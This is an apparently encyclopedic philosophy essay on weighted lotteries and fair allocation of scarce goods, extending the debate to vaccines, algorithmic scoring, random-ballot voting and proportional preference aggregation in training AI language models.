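If three patients have claims of strengths 3, 2 and 1, the total is 6 and their chances are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A fourth patient with a claim of strength 6 would halve all three chances without changing the ratios between them. If all the claims are equally strong, each of n patients has a 1/n chance, which is Kamm's baseline chance.

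Broome asks only that equal claims receive equal satisfaction, that stronger claims receive more than weaker ones, and that weaker claims receive some. Exact proportionality meets these conditions, but so do other formulas. Squaring the strengths, for example, would give the three patients chances of 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14.

Broome's main argument for giving weaker claims a chance starts with two equally hungry people and enough food for one. Each should have a 50 per cent chance. If one of them turns out to be very slightly less hungry, it would be odd for that person's chance to fall from 50 per cent to nothing. He adds that if lotteries were right only when claims were exactly equal, the smallest difference in strength would always outweigh the fairness of holding one, and fairness seems more important than that.

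This is a good argument for a lottery when claims are nearly equal, but it doesn't show that people with much weaker claims should get a chance. Someone could accept it and let the weaker person's chance fall smoothly from 50 per cent when the claims are equal to zero when the weaker claim is half as strong as the other.

### Fairness without satisfying anyone

Broome thinks fairness is purely comparative, so a doctor with one dose of medicine and two equally sick patients would be perfectly fair if she gave it to neither. The patients' claims also give her a reason to satisfy them, but Broome treats this as a requirement separate from fairness. As Piller explains, a lottery is only second best for fairness, because it gives the patients the same chance but not the same result.

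The benefit of using the good may not always be worth this unfairness. Piller imagines two children who want different family outings on a Sunday afternoon. Each would rather stay at home than see the other win a lottery. On Broome's theory they have a reason for this, because staying at home is fairer than any lottery.

Brad Hooker thinks this makes fairness too easy to achieve. If he owes two people money and burns it instead of paying them, he has treated them equally, but it sounds wrong to say he has treated them fairly. Piller discusses a similar case in which he marks his students' essays by rolling dice. Piller replies that this may be unjust without being unfair. If he made an exception for one student, marked that essay properly and gave it a low mark, the student could complain about not getting the same chance with the dice as everyone else. That complaint is purely comparative,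 and Piller thinks we need a concept for it, whether or not we call it fairness.

This seems right, and it makes the disagreement partly verbal. But it means that a procedure can be very fair in Broome's sense and still be terrible. Van Gils points out that if one claim is nine times as strong as another, chances of 9 per cent and 1 per cent have the right ratio, just as 90 and 10 do. In the first lottery, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody gets the good. On Broome's theory the first lottery may well be fairer, since it is more likely to end with equal outcomes, and only the separate requirement to satisfy claims counts against it.

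In Hirose's example of the two loaves, sharing them is fairer than tossing a coin for both. This counts against the view that an equal chance is as good as an equal share. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager come close to that view when they describe a lottery as an equal division of a good that cannot otherwise be divided. Broome ranks any lottery below an outcome in which both people get what they are due, so he can agree with Hirose.

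### What a chance is worth

Broome calls a chance of getting the good a "surrogate satisfaction". Henning takes this to mean that a chance is itself a benefit that partly makes up for not getting the good, and he argues against this view. Suppose several hungry people want one can of food. The organizers could give everyone a can opener and then decide who gets the can, or they could give an opener only to the person who gets the can. Under the first procedure, it is in everyone's interest to take an opener. But this gives nobody a reason to prefer that procedure, and it would be a mean joke to tell the losers that at least they got an opener. Henning thinks chances may be like this. If there is going to be a lottery, you want as good a chance as possible, but this does not show that a lottery is better for you than some other procedure.

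He also returns to the rescuer who has already written down the name of the person she will save. Suppose you think the name is slightly more likely than not to be yours. If a chance in a lottery were an extra benefit, it could be rational to hope for a coin toss instead, even though you thought it made you less likely to live. Henning calls this a nonsense possibility that comes from double counting. In another example, you have lost a coin toss and are about to die when the authorities consider holding a new draw in which your chance would be below 50 per cent. You would hardly protest that this deprived you of the chance you had before.

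Piller replies that Henning has misread Broome. Piller takes Broome to mean that a lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness but does nothing to satisfy the losers' claims. Equal chances matter because giving them is one way of treating people equally, whether or not a chance is worth having for its own sake.

Henning might answer that giving everyone a can opener also treats people equally. But only the chances affect who gets the can, so fairness can reasonably be concerned with chances and not with openers. The example of the written name is harder to dismiss, because a rescuer who wrote down a name without favouring anyone also seems to have treated both people alike. Piller's reply therefore explains how a lottery can be fair, but it does not show that a rescuer has to hold one. Broome does not claim that she always must, because he thinks withholding the good is sometimes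 better.

### Much weaker claims

Hooker's other objection concerns claims of very different strengths. In his example, you need a medicine to save your life, and he needs it to save his little finger. If a life is about a thousand times as important as a finger, a weighted lottery would give him about a one in a thousand chance of getting the medicine. Hooker asks why anyone should take even this risk with your life. He thinks it would be completely fair to give you the medicine without a lottery.

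Piller partly agrees, but thinks the example mixes up fairness with the size of the benefit. In his own example, two people have finished a job early and one can go home. If they did almost the same amount of work, he would hold a weighted lottery. If one did nine times as much as the other, he thinks a lottery with chances of 90 and 10 per cent would risk a seriously unfair result, and the person who did more should go home without one.

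Piller explains the difference by comparing two kinds of unfairness. Without a lottery, the person with the weaker claim loses the chance he was due. With one, he may win over someone with a stronger claim. When the claims are in the ratio 51 to 49, losing the chance is a serious unfairness and a win for the weaker claim is a minor one. At 90 to 10, Piller thinks the reverse is true. He therefore reads Broome as recommending weighted lotteries only for claims of similar strength. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, goes further and argues that any fairness a lottery adds matters only after we have made the outcome as fair as possible. That seems to rule out a lottery even at 51 to 49.

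Van Gils objects that Piller ignores how unlikely a very weak claim is to win. He treats the good as worth 100 units and measures the unfairness of an outcome by how many more units the winner gets than he was due. With claims of 90 and 10, the stronger claimant gets 10 units too many if he wins, and the weaker gets 90 too many if he wins. The expected surplus is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90, or 18 units. With claims of 51 and 49, it is 49.98 units. Van Gils concludes that unfair outcomes are a greater worry when the claims are close, which is the opposite of what Piller thought.

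But giving the good directly to the person with the stronger claim also produces a surplus, and the lottery should be judged by how much it adds to that surplus.

| | Claims of 51 and 49 | Claims of 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surplus with a weighted lottery | 49.98 | 18 |
| Surplus if the stronger claim wins outright | 49 | 10 |
| Added by the lottery | 0.98 | 8 |
| Chance the weaker claimant loses without a lottery | 49 points | 10 points |

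On this comparison, van Gils's own numbers support Piller. At 51 to 49, a lottery adds less than one unit of unfairness to the outcome and preserves the weaker claim's 49 per cent chance. At 90 to 10, it adds eight units and preserves a chance of only 10 per cent. If a unit of this unfairness is as bad as a percentage point of lost chance, the lottery is still fairer in both cases. For an outright win to be fairer, a unit would have to be 50 times as bad as a lost point in the first case, but only 1.25 times as bad in the second. Piller's view that the stronger claim should win outright at 90 to 10 is therefore reasonable, though we need not accept it.

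All this depends on how we measure the unfairness of giving someone the wrong chance. *Measuring a Neglected Type of Lottery Unfairness* (Vong 2017) considers someone who should have had a 50 per cent chance but gets only 40 per cent. Vong argues for four criteria that a measure of this unfairness must meet, and defends a measure he calls the Asymmetrical Proportional View. Proportional and absolute measures differ most for weak claims. A person whose chance falls from 50 per cent to 40 loses ten percentage points, as does a person whose chance falls from 10 per cent to zero, but the first loses a fifth of his chance and the second loses all of it.

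Van Gils also considers a proportional measure, under which taking away someone's whole chance is equally unfair whether the person was due 49 per cent or 10. This would undermine Piller's distinction. The measure also highlights that an allocator who is worried that a weak claim will win can reduce its chance from 10 per cent to 5 instead of to zero, an option Piller leaves out.

### Measuring strength

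To use the formula, we need a number for the strength of each claim. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood argue that we usually can't get one. Suppose that without a medicine, Ann will die and Bryant will lose a finger. If Bryant is replaced by Charles, who will lose an arm, Charles should have a better chance against Ann than Bryant had, but nobody seems able to say how much better. They conclude that fairness cannot require us to work out these chances, because it cannot require the impossible.

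Sharadin replies that the argument would also rule out dividing grain in proportion to people's claims, since that too requires knowing how strong the claims are. Yet even critics of weighted lotteries accept that this is the fair way to divide grain. He adds that we need to know only the relative strengths of claims. If Ann and Amy will both die without the medicine, each should have a one-half chance, and we don't need to know how strong a claim to life is. More generally, he distinguishes what fairness requires from what must be true for us to be able to do it. Similarly, a theory of rational belief can specify how people's degrees of confidence should fit together without explaining how to work those degrees out.

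This protects Broome's theory, but it is little help to a doctor who has to choose between an arm and a finger. Relative strengths also have to be ratios, which is demanding. If we multiply strengths of 3, 2 and 1 by ten, the chances stay the same. If we instead add ten to each, giving 13, 12 and 11, the chances change from 50, 33 and 17 per cent to about 36, 33 and 31. The numbers therefore need a meaningful zero. Temperatures in Celsius don't have one, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Piller notes that standard utility theory gives us a scale like Celsius, on which it makes no sense to say that one loss is twice as bad as another.

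Some claims can be measured on a suitable scale. If desert depends on hours of work, someone who worked nine hours gets a 90 per cent chance against 10 per cent for someone who worked one. Urgency is harder to measure. A nurse may be able to rank three patients by urgency, but strengths of 100, 2 and 1 would fit her ranking as well as 3, 2 and 1.

Need has a natural scale if we measure it in years of life, but we still have to decide what people have a claim to. Suppose a drug would give a young patient another 60 years and an old one another 12. The young patient's chance might be 5/6 if they have claims to a long life, but it should be 1/2 if they only have claims to treatment. As Piller says, Broome's theory does not settle which of these they have a claim to.

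For people who think such comparisons are always rough, Piller suggests that the allocator could pick a chance at random from a range and then hold a lottery with those odds. If one person may lose an arm and another a finger, he would accept any chance from about 75 to 98 per cent for the first person. But if every number in that range is equally likely, this is equivalent to a single lottery that gives the first person an 86.5 per cent chance, so the allocator is still choosing a precise number, though less obviously.

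Even with a perfect scale, it isn't clear that chances should be proportional to the size of the benefit. Segal (2004), in *Fair Bias*, imagines that one person would gain 30 units from a good and another would gain 15. Proportional chances are 2/3 and 1/3, which makes their expected benefits 20 and 5. The first person would gain only twice as much from the good, but his expected benefit is four times as large because his chance is also doubled. A coin toss would give them expected benefits of 15 and 7.5, in the same ratio as the benefits themselves.

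Segal shows that chances proportional to the strength of individuals' claims are best if society wants to maximize the sum of the square roots of people's expected benefits. When two people stand against one and all would benefit equally, the same aim gives the pair a 4/5 chance instead of Kamm's 2/3. Society would have to maximize the product of everyone's expected benefits to get 2/3, but two individuals would then always have even chances, however much more one of them needed the good. Segal prefers the sum of square roots, though on his account no single aim of this kind justifies making chances proportional to both numbers and strength.

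### One life against a thousand sore throats

Weighting chances by both numbers and strength can also leave a very strong claim with too small a chance. Suppose that a life has a weight of 100 and a sore throat has a weight of 1. A doctor can use a drug either to save one person's life or to cure 1,000 people's sore throats. If the 1,000 pool their claims, the dying person's chance is 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. Giving a life more weight would raise this chance, but enough additional sore throats would make it tiny again.

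The dying person's chance is just as low if claims are not pooled. Suppose the drug can cure only one sore throat. Each of the 1,000 people then has a separate chance of 1/1,100, and the dying person still has only 9 per cent. This is even worse, because about 91 per cent of the time the doctor lets someone die to cure a single sore throat. Segal's two aims give the dying person an even smaller chance when the drug can cure all 1,000. Maximizing the sum of the square roots gives 1 in 10,001, and maximizing the product gives 1 in 1,001.

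The most obvious remedy is to leave the sore throats out, as Kamm does when she calls a cure for one an irrelevant good. The doctor then saves the life without a draw. But this overrides weaker claims completely, which Broome said was unfair, and it needs a cut-off. Suppose the dying person's claim has strength 100, and other claims count only if they are at least a tenth as strong. A thousand people with claims of strength 9.9 would not affect the dying person's chance, but a thousand with claims of strength 10 would reduce it from certainty to about 1 per cent.

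Leaving out irrelevant claims becomes harder when there are more than two groups. Suppose a life has a weight of 100, an arm 20 and a finger 4, with the same cut-off. The claim to the finger is relevant next to the claim to the arm, but not next to the claim to life. If the doctor leaves it out, she ignores a claim that is a fifth as strong as one she is considering. If she includes it, she reduces the dying person's chance for the sake of a finger. Van Gils argues that every view of this kind works only for two groups.

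Other remedies keep people with sore throats in the draw but give their claims less influence. The doctor could square the strength of each person's claim before adding up each side, or compare only the strongest claim on each side.

| How the doctor sets the chances | One life v 1,000 sore throats | One life v five lives |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the strengths | 9% | 17% |
| Square each strength, then add | 91% | 17% |
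| Compare the strongest claim on each side | 99% | 50% |
| Leave out irrelevant claims | 100% | 17% |

Squaring the strength of each claim works well for 1,000 sore throats, but with 100,000 the dying person's chance is back to 9 per cent. Comparing only the strongest claim on each side protects the dying person against any number of sore throats, but when all the claims are equal it gives each side an even chance, as Taurek's coin toss does.

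Van Gils prefers a view that works for any number of groups, even though it lets enough small claims outweigh a life. For anyone who finds that unacceptable, the best option is probably to leave out the weakest claims and accept the cut-off. The cut-off can produce strange results for claims near it, but giving the dying person a 9 per cent chance is worse.

### Lotteries for vaccines and treatments

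Health-care providers have used lotteries to allocate COVID-19 treatments, and some public schools and medical schools have used them for admissions (Jain, Creel and Wilson 2024, *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*). Philosophers had proposed lotteries for a pandemic well before 2020. Saunders (2018), in *Equality in the Allocation of Scarce Vaccines*, compares two of these proposals. Hugh McLachlan would give health-care workers priority, because they take risks on the state's behalf, and give everyone else an equal chance of an effective dose. Martin Peterson would use a weighted lottery that gives people who are more likely to die without the vaccine a better chance of getting it, so that everyone's chance of surviving is as equal as possible.

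Peterson's lottery is close to Broome's in simple cases. Suppose there is one fully effective dose for two people, whose risks of dying without it are 40 and 20 per cent. Giving them chances of 2/3 and 1/3 of getting the dose leaves each with a 13.3 per cent risk of dying. Broome's formula gives the same chances if the strength of a claim is proportional to risk.

The two lotteries differ when three people face risks of 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Broome's formula gives them chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which leaves risks of 15, 13.3 and 8.3 per cent. To keep the highest risk as low as possible, the allocator must give them chances of 60, 40 and 0 per cent, which leaves risks of 12, 12 and 10 per cent. Equalizing survival can therefore leave the person with the weakest claim no chance of the vaccine. He has no complaint if the aim is equal safety, since he is still the least likely to die, but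 he does if everyone with a claim should get some chance.

Saunders argues that treating people impartially does not require equal chances of either kind. In one of his cases, Alpha is already very sick and needs 100 ml of vaccine, while Beta and Gamma need 50 ml each to avoid falling ill. Only 100 ml is available. The state could treat this as two doses and hold a separate draw for each among those who still need vaccine. Alpha has to win both draws, so her chance is 1/9, while Beta and Gamma have a chance of 11/18 each. Everyone in a given draw has the same chance of winning it, but the two who need less are more than five times as likely to get enough. The procedure is also wasteful, because five times out of nine Alpha wins exactly one dose, which does her no good.

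In Saunders's other case, someone should get a better chance without having a stronger claim. A pharmaceutical worker could increase the vaccine supply if she were healthy. Suppose there are 100 people and 10 doses, and vaccinating her first would produce 10 more. An equal lottery for the original doses gives everyone a 10 per cent chance. If she gets the first dose, the other 99 people share 19 doses and each have about a 19 per cent chance. Saunders calls giving her priority unfair but good policy, because it makes everyone else better off too. Her usefulness is a reason to vaccinate her but not a claim she has, so Broome's formula would leave it out.

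### When software scores the claims

Employers and hospitals increasingly use machine learning to score applicants or patients, then choose those with the highest scores. Jain and colleagues argue that these institutions should often hold a weighted lottery instead. One of their reasons, which is also Broome's, is that always choosing the highest score gives no chance to a patient whose claim to a kidney is only slightly weaker than another's.

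Their other reasons concern mistakes. A score only estimates the strength of someone's claim, and people who look the same in the data may differ greatly. In one standard data set used to predict who has a high income, 95 per cent of people have recorded features that appear with both high and low incomes. Equally accurate models can also give the same person different scores. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood treated uncertainty about the strength of claims as an objection to weighted lotteries, but Jain and colleagues point out that it affects every method of allocation. They think this uncertainty makes a lottery more appropriate, because always choosing the top scores repeats the same errors.

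The errors matter more when many organizations rely on the same scores. More than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring software. Suppose that five employers each choose one of the same ten applicants, and all of them use the same ranking. One person gets all five offers and the other nine get none. If each employer drew one of the ten at random with equal chances, an applicant would have a 59 per cent chance of getting no offers. (The contrast is smaller in practice, since someone with five offers can accept only one, and the other employers will move down the list.)

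When there are several places, Jain and colleagues would fill them one at a time. In each round, a person's chance is their score divided by the total score of everyone still waiting. With two places and scores of 3, 2 and 1, the overall chances are 85, 73 and 42 per cent. The person with the strongest claim has only about twice the chance of the person with the weakest, although the claim is three times as strong. Exactly proportional chances would be 100, 67 and 33 per cent. With scores of 4, 1 and 1, proportional chances would be impossible because the first person would need a chance of 133 per cent. Drawing in rounds still meets Broome's looser conditions, since a higher score always gives a better chance and everyone with a claim has some chance.

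Organizations cannot get the same effect by making their software equally accurate for different groups. Castro's *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* criticizes the philosopher Sune Holm's attempt to apply Broome's theory this way. Holm assumed that if a system wrongly flags innocent Black and white defendants as future criminals at the same rate, each innocent defendant has the same chance of being flagged. But most of these systems always give the same answer for the same data, so once a defendant's data are in, his chance is either zero or one.

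Castro suggests asking instead whether the answer would have changed if, for instance, the defendant's race had been different. On his view, even a draw with a predetermined result can be fair if nothing irrelevant to people's claims affects who wins. This is a useful test for bias, but a system could pass it and still give every kidney to the patient with the highest score. Someone who accepts Broome's argument about slightly weaker claims would still want a draw.

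## Proportional chances in voting and in training AI models

A weighted draw can also settle what a group should do when its members disagree. In a random ballot, each voter names one option, and a single ballot drawn at random decides for everyone. If 30 per cent of voters name the same option, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Timmermann's individualist lottery works the same way. It picks one person at random from those in danger, and the winner's companions are saved too, just as everyone who named the winning option gets what they voted for.

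### Equal votes without majority rule

Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, argues that a random ballot is democratic and treats voters as equals, although it is not majority rule. He calls a group democratic if its decisions respond to its members' expressed wishes, and politically equal if each member has an equal chance of influencing those decisions. The random ballot meets both conditions because every ballot has an equal chance of deciding the outcome. Voters' chances of getting their way still differ, depending on how many others agree with them.

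Under majority rule, if five out of nine voters always vote together, the other four have no influence. Saunders imagines a society in which three quarters always want the cheaper option and one quarter always want the more beautiful one. If they make four decisions by majority rule, the larger group wins all four. Tossing a coin would give each group two decisions on average, which he also thinks unfair when one group is three times the size of the other. The random ballot would give the larger group three decisions and the smaller group one on average, though the smaller group would still have a 32 per cent chance of losing all four.

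With proportional chances, people get their way less often overall than under majority rule. If five people disagree with three over eight decisions, majority rule gives each of the five their way eight times, or 40 times in total. If the five instead win five decisions and the three win three, the total is 34. Saunders still prefers proportional chances because they give everyone some share in running the group.

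He finds a weighted lottery easier to defend here than in a rescue. The option with more votes may not be the better one, since some voters may care much more than others. People also want their votes to count, not just to win. But he recommends the random ballot only where the same minority would otherwise keep losing. Where majorities shift from issue to issue, most people can expect to win more often than they lose, and majority rule serves them better. His argument is about conflicts of interest. On questions of fact, a majority may be more likely to be right than a single voter.

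One worry is that extremists will sometimes win. A group with 1 per cent of the votes has a 63 per cent chance of winning at least one of a hundred decisions. Saunders replies that extremists' policies are wrong because they are unjust, which would be just as bad if a majority voted for them, and that a group need not put every question to a vote. This seems right, but limiting the ballot gives a lot of power to whoever decides which options may appear on it.

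Heitzig and Simmons, in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, measure a group's power by the winning probability it can guarantee to an option of its choice, however everyone else votes. Under majority rule, a united group with 49 per cent of the votes has no power in this sense, while one with 51 per cent has all of it. A minority with its fair share of seats in a parliament may therefore have no power there. Under the random ballot, a group's power equals its share of the votes.

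Some draws fall between proportional chances and majority rule. If the organizers of a large vote keep drawing ballots until one option has come up twice, a group with 30 per cent of the votes can guarantee its option a 21.6 per cent chance, and a group with 70 per cent can guarantee 78.4 per cent.

### The compromise that nobody names

Suppose two blocs each contain half the voters. Each bloc values its favourite option at 1, the other bloc's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.8. The random ballot never picks the compromise, because nobody votes for it. Each favourite wins half the time, so every voter gets 0.5 on average, while the compromise would give everyone 0.8.

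A voter has no reason to name the compromise. Her ballot matters only if the draw picks it, and she then gets 1 if she named her favourite but 0.8 if she named the compromise. Nobody can gain by lying about their favourite for the same reason, which is one advantage of the random ballot.

Heitzig and Simmons describe two methods that can let the compromise win while still giving each group power in proportion to its size. In the Nash Lottery, voters rate every option from 0 to 100, and the organizers choose the winning probabilities that maximize the product of everyone's expected ratings. If the compromise has probability c and the two favourites share the rest equally, each voter in the example has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.3c. This is highest when c is 1, so the compromise is certain to win.

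If there is no compromise and the blocs have 70 and 30 per cent of the voters, the organizers choose the p that maximizes p^0.7 × (1 − p)^0.3, which is 0.7, the same as in a random ballot. Segal found that maximizing a product of this kind gives Kamm's odds in rescues. But the method can behave oddly. In one of Heitzig and Simmons's examples, when a voter raises her rating of one option, the chance of a different option, which she rates at zero, rises from zero to 50 per cent.

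Their other method, Maximal Partial Consensus or MaxParC, avoids this by treating ratings as conditional promises. A voter who rates an option at 30 promises to approve it if fewer than 30 per cent of voters withhold approval. The organizers work out who approves what, draw one ballot, and choose the most widely approved option among those that its voter approves. In the example, everyone can rate the compromise so low that the promise takes effect only if all the others approve too. They then all approve it, and it wins. A voter who withdrew her promise would release everyone else from theirs, and the group would fall back on the random draw, which is worth 0.5 to her.

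The two methods also work when only some voters can agree on a compromise. Suppose three factions have 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the votes, and the first two would both accept a compromise that the third dislikes. The random ballot gives the three factions' favourites chances of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The Nash Lottery and MaxParC instead give the compromise a 70 per cent chance and the third faction's favourite a 30 per cent chance.

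Heitzig and Simmons compared ten voting methods in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. They scored each voter's satisfaction from 0 per cent for the voter's least preferred option to 100 per cent for the favourite. The average was about 67 per cent for four common majoritarian methods, 61 per cent for the Nash Lottery and MaxParC, and 57 per cent for the random ballot. These figures depend on how the simulated voters behave, but they suggest the random ballot reduces average satisfaction moderately.

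*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the best option is better than the random ballot's average result by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of options.

### How training magnifies a majority

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, face a similar problem when people disagree about how a model should answer. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. The developers fit a reward model, which scores answers to predict these comparisons, and then train the language model to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

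Fitting one set of scores to the preferences of people who disagree amounts to holding a vote. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that with enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often a randomly chosen person would prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

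With two possible answers, the more popular one gets the higher score, and training then magnifies its lead. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out by how much. Suppose that a share p of people prefer one answer and that the model was equally likely to give either before training. Afterwards, the odds in favour of that answer are

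(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for straying, which developers usually set between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80 per cent of people prefer an answer and β is 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. This is still a weighted lottery, but it weights each group by the tenth power of its size. A split of 51 to 49 becomes 60 to 40 when β is 0.1 and 98 to 2 when β is 0.01. If everyone uses the same model, the larger group's answer then appears almost everywhere.

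Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, so that developers can control how varied a model's answers are separately from how far it strays from the original model. At one setting, the chances of different answers match the population's preferences, apart from any bias the model had before training. They got the best results somewhere between this setting and standard training. One reason may be that some disagreement is error. In a data set they used, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and much of this was probably noise. Following the majority is a sensible way to correct mistakes, so the case for proportional answers, like Saunders's case for the random ballot, is strongest where people really want different things.

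### Proportional answers from comparisons

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, set out four requirements for a fair training method, two of which are new. The other two are that moving an answer up someone's ranking must never reduce its chance of being chosen, and that an answer everyone prefers to another must have at least as high a chance as that other answer.

- **Population-proportional alignment:** Each answer's chance must be at least some fraction α of the share of people whose favourite it is. When α is 1, the chances are exactly proportional.
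- **Population-bounded manipulability:** A group that misreports its preferences can raise its favourite's chance only up to a limit that depends on the group's size, and can make it certain only if the group is the whole population.

The random ballot meets all four requirements, with α equal to 1. RLHF fails both of the new ones. But developers cannot run a random ballot on pooled comparisons, because different populations can produce the same data. In the example of the two blocs, people prefer each option to each other option exactly half the time. The data would look the same if no bloc favoured option A, and half the people instead ranked the compromise first, A second and option B last, while the other half ranked B first, A second and the compromise last.

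Kim and colleagues therefore work with upper limits. People prefer their favourite answer in every comparison, so the share of people whose favourite is a given answer cannot exceed u, the lowest share of comparisons it wins against any alternative. If an answer has two rivals and wins 40 per cent of comparisons against one and 70 per cent against the other, its u is 0.4. The algorithm gives each answer a chance equal to its u divided by the sum of all the u's. Each group's favourite gets a chance of at least the group's share of the population divided by that sum, so the chances are exactly proportional when the u's add up to one.

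With the two blocs, all three options have a u of one half, so each gets a one-third chance. Each bloc's favourite therefore gets two thirds of its proportional share. The voters get 0.6 on average, which is better than the random ballot's 0.5, but only because the algorithm cannot rule out that the compromise is many people's favourite. The algorithm does not look for compromises, and comparisons alone would not show that this one is worth 0.8 to everyone. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can reveal a population's mixture of preferences.

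The limit on manipulation is looser than in a random ballot. A group with 30 per cent of the population might, in the worst case, raise its favourite's chance to 65 per cent by misreporting.

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. For the language model, they used simulated preferences about colours, and comparisons that another AI model, GPT-4.1, made on behalf of groups that wanted different levels of expertise or styles of answer. The win rate below is how often people would prefer the result to a random film or to the original model's answer. The standard method was RLHF for the films and direct preference optimization, a shortcut version of RLHF, for the language model.

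| Test | Win rate, proportional method | α, proportional method | Win rate, standard method | α, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 60% | 0.49 | 78% | 0 |
| Colours | 62% | 0.09 | 86% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76% | 0.14 | 77% | 0.13 |
| Style | 84% | 0.50 | 85% | 0.38 |

With the films, every group got at least about half its proportional share, but the win rate fell by 18 percentage points. The language model results were weaker. The worst-served group got only 9 per cent of its share in the colour test, and the method barely improved on standard training in the expertise test. Since α measures only the worst-served group's share, most groups may have done better than these figures suggest. Still, the experiments are better evidence that the idea works on film rankings than that it makes a language model's answers proportional.

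Developers who know each person's preferences can avoid the problem with pooled comparisons. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider drawing one person at random and training a model entirely on that person's preferences. They prove that, if people's preferences take a certain simple mathematical form, a single model can give everyone the same expected benefit as the draw. But the benefits match only on average across all the model's decisions, so the model may not reproduce the population's split on each question.

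### Lotteries that follow the majority

Some researchers recommend a different kind of randomization, the maximal lottery. It gives each possible answer a chance of being chosen, set so that people would not, on balance, prefer any other set of chances. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) show in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates the maximal lottery.

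A maximal lottery often involves no randomness. If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, that answer gets a probability of 1, even if the majority is only 51 per cent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as an advantage. In their example, two people rank red first, green second and blue last, and three people rank blue first, red second and green last. A maximal lottery is certain to pick blue, most people's favourite, but the Borda count picks red, by 7 points to blue's 6.

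| Method | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, with no penalty for straying | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Random ballot | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Kim and colleagues' algorithm | 60% | 40% | 0 |

Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always choose such a majority winner and also guarantee every group some fraction of its proportional share. Their algorithm lets developers adjust the balance between these two aims, but they still have to decide which matters more.

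A maximal lottery gives more than one answer a chance only when majority preferences form a cycle (or tie), and even then the chances need not be proportional. If 40 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The maximal lottery gives A a 50 per cent chance, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent, so C has a bigger chance than B although fewer people rank it first.

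Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, where they used maximal lotteries to choose among AI models. They took votes from LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers, and divided them by the language of the question. The maximal lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the best overall but did much worse in some languages. They propose a robust lottery that makes the worst result for any language group as good as possible, which in this case spread the probability over four models. This protects minorities, but not in proportion to their size, since a tiny group can affect the result as much as a large one.

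### Answers and control

Proportional training divides a model's answers among the views people hold. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 per cent of people favour a higher minimum wage, 20 per cent education and training, 15 per cent a basic income and 10 per cent lower taxes on the wealthy. A proportional model would give each answer about that often, so someone who asked only once would hear just one of them.

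A draw often seems unnecessary here. Halpern and colleagues note that a model could instead present several answers or adapt to the person asking. If Broome is right that a chance of getting something is only second best to a share of it, setting out all four views in one reply is fairer than picking one at random. The case for a draw is stronger when a model has to make a single decision for many people, such as who gets a kidney.

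Proportional answers can also hide unfairness between groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can match a whole population's answers while misrepresenting particular groups within it. If one half of a population splits 90 to 10 on a question and the other half splits 30 to 70, the overall split is 60 to 40. A model that gave those odds when asked to speak for either half would misrepresent it. Developers also have to say whose preferences count, because the people who rate answers may be quite unlike those who use the model or are affected by it.

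None of this training divides control of the model. The developer still chooses the raters, the questions and how steep the odds are, and can retrain the model or shut it down. A group with 30 per cent of the raters might see its preferred answers 30 per cent of the time in one version and never in the next. By Heitzig and Simmons's measure, such a group has no power over the model, because it cannot guarantee its answers any chance if the developer decides otherwise.

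## How drawing a controller of an AI differs from choosing whom to rescue

Suppose many people have to settle the aims or instructions of a powerful shared AI that will affect them all. They cannot agree, so someone suggests a random ballot in which the person drawn directs the AI. The odds would be the same as in a proportional lottery for a rescue, but control of an AI is a different kind of prize. People may be able to share it, they may not want much more of it than they need to run their own lives, and the winner can use it against the losers.

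### Dividing control instead of drawing for it

The drug's owner has a reason to hold a lottery only because he cannot divide the drug so that it saves all six people. People can often divide control of an AI, and they can then give each claimant a proportional share of control instead of a proportional chance of getting all of it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss a philanthropist who is unsure which moral theory is right. She can split her donations among the charities that the theories recommend, in proportion to her confidence in each theory, so she doesn't need to pick one by lottery and give it everything.

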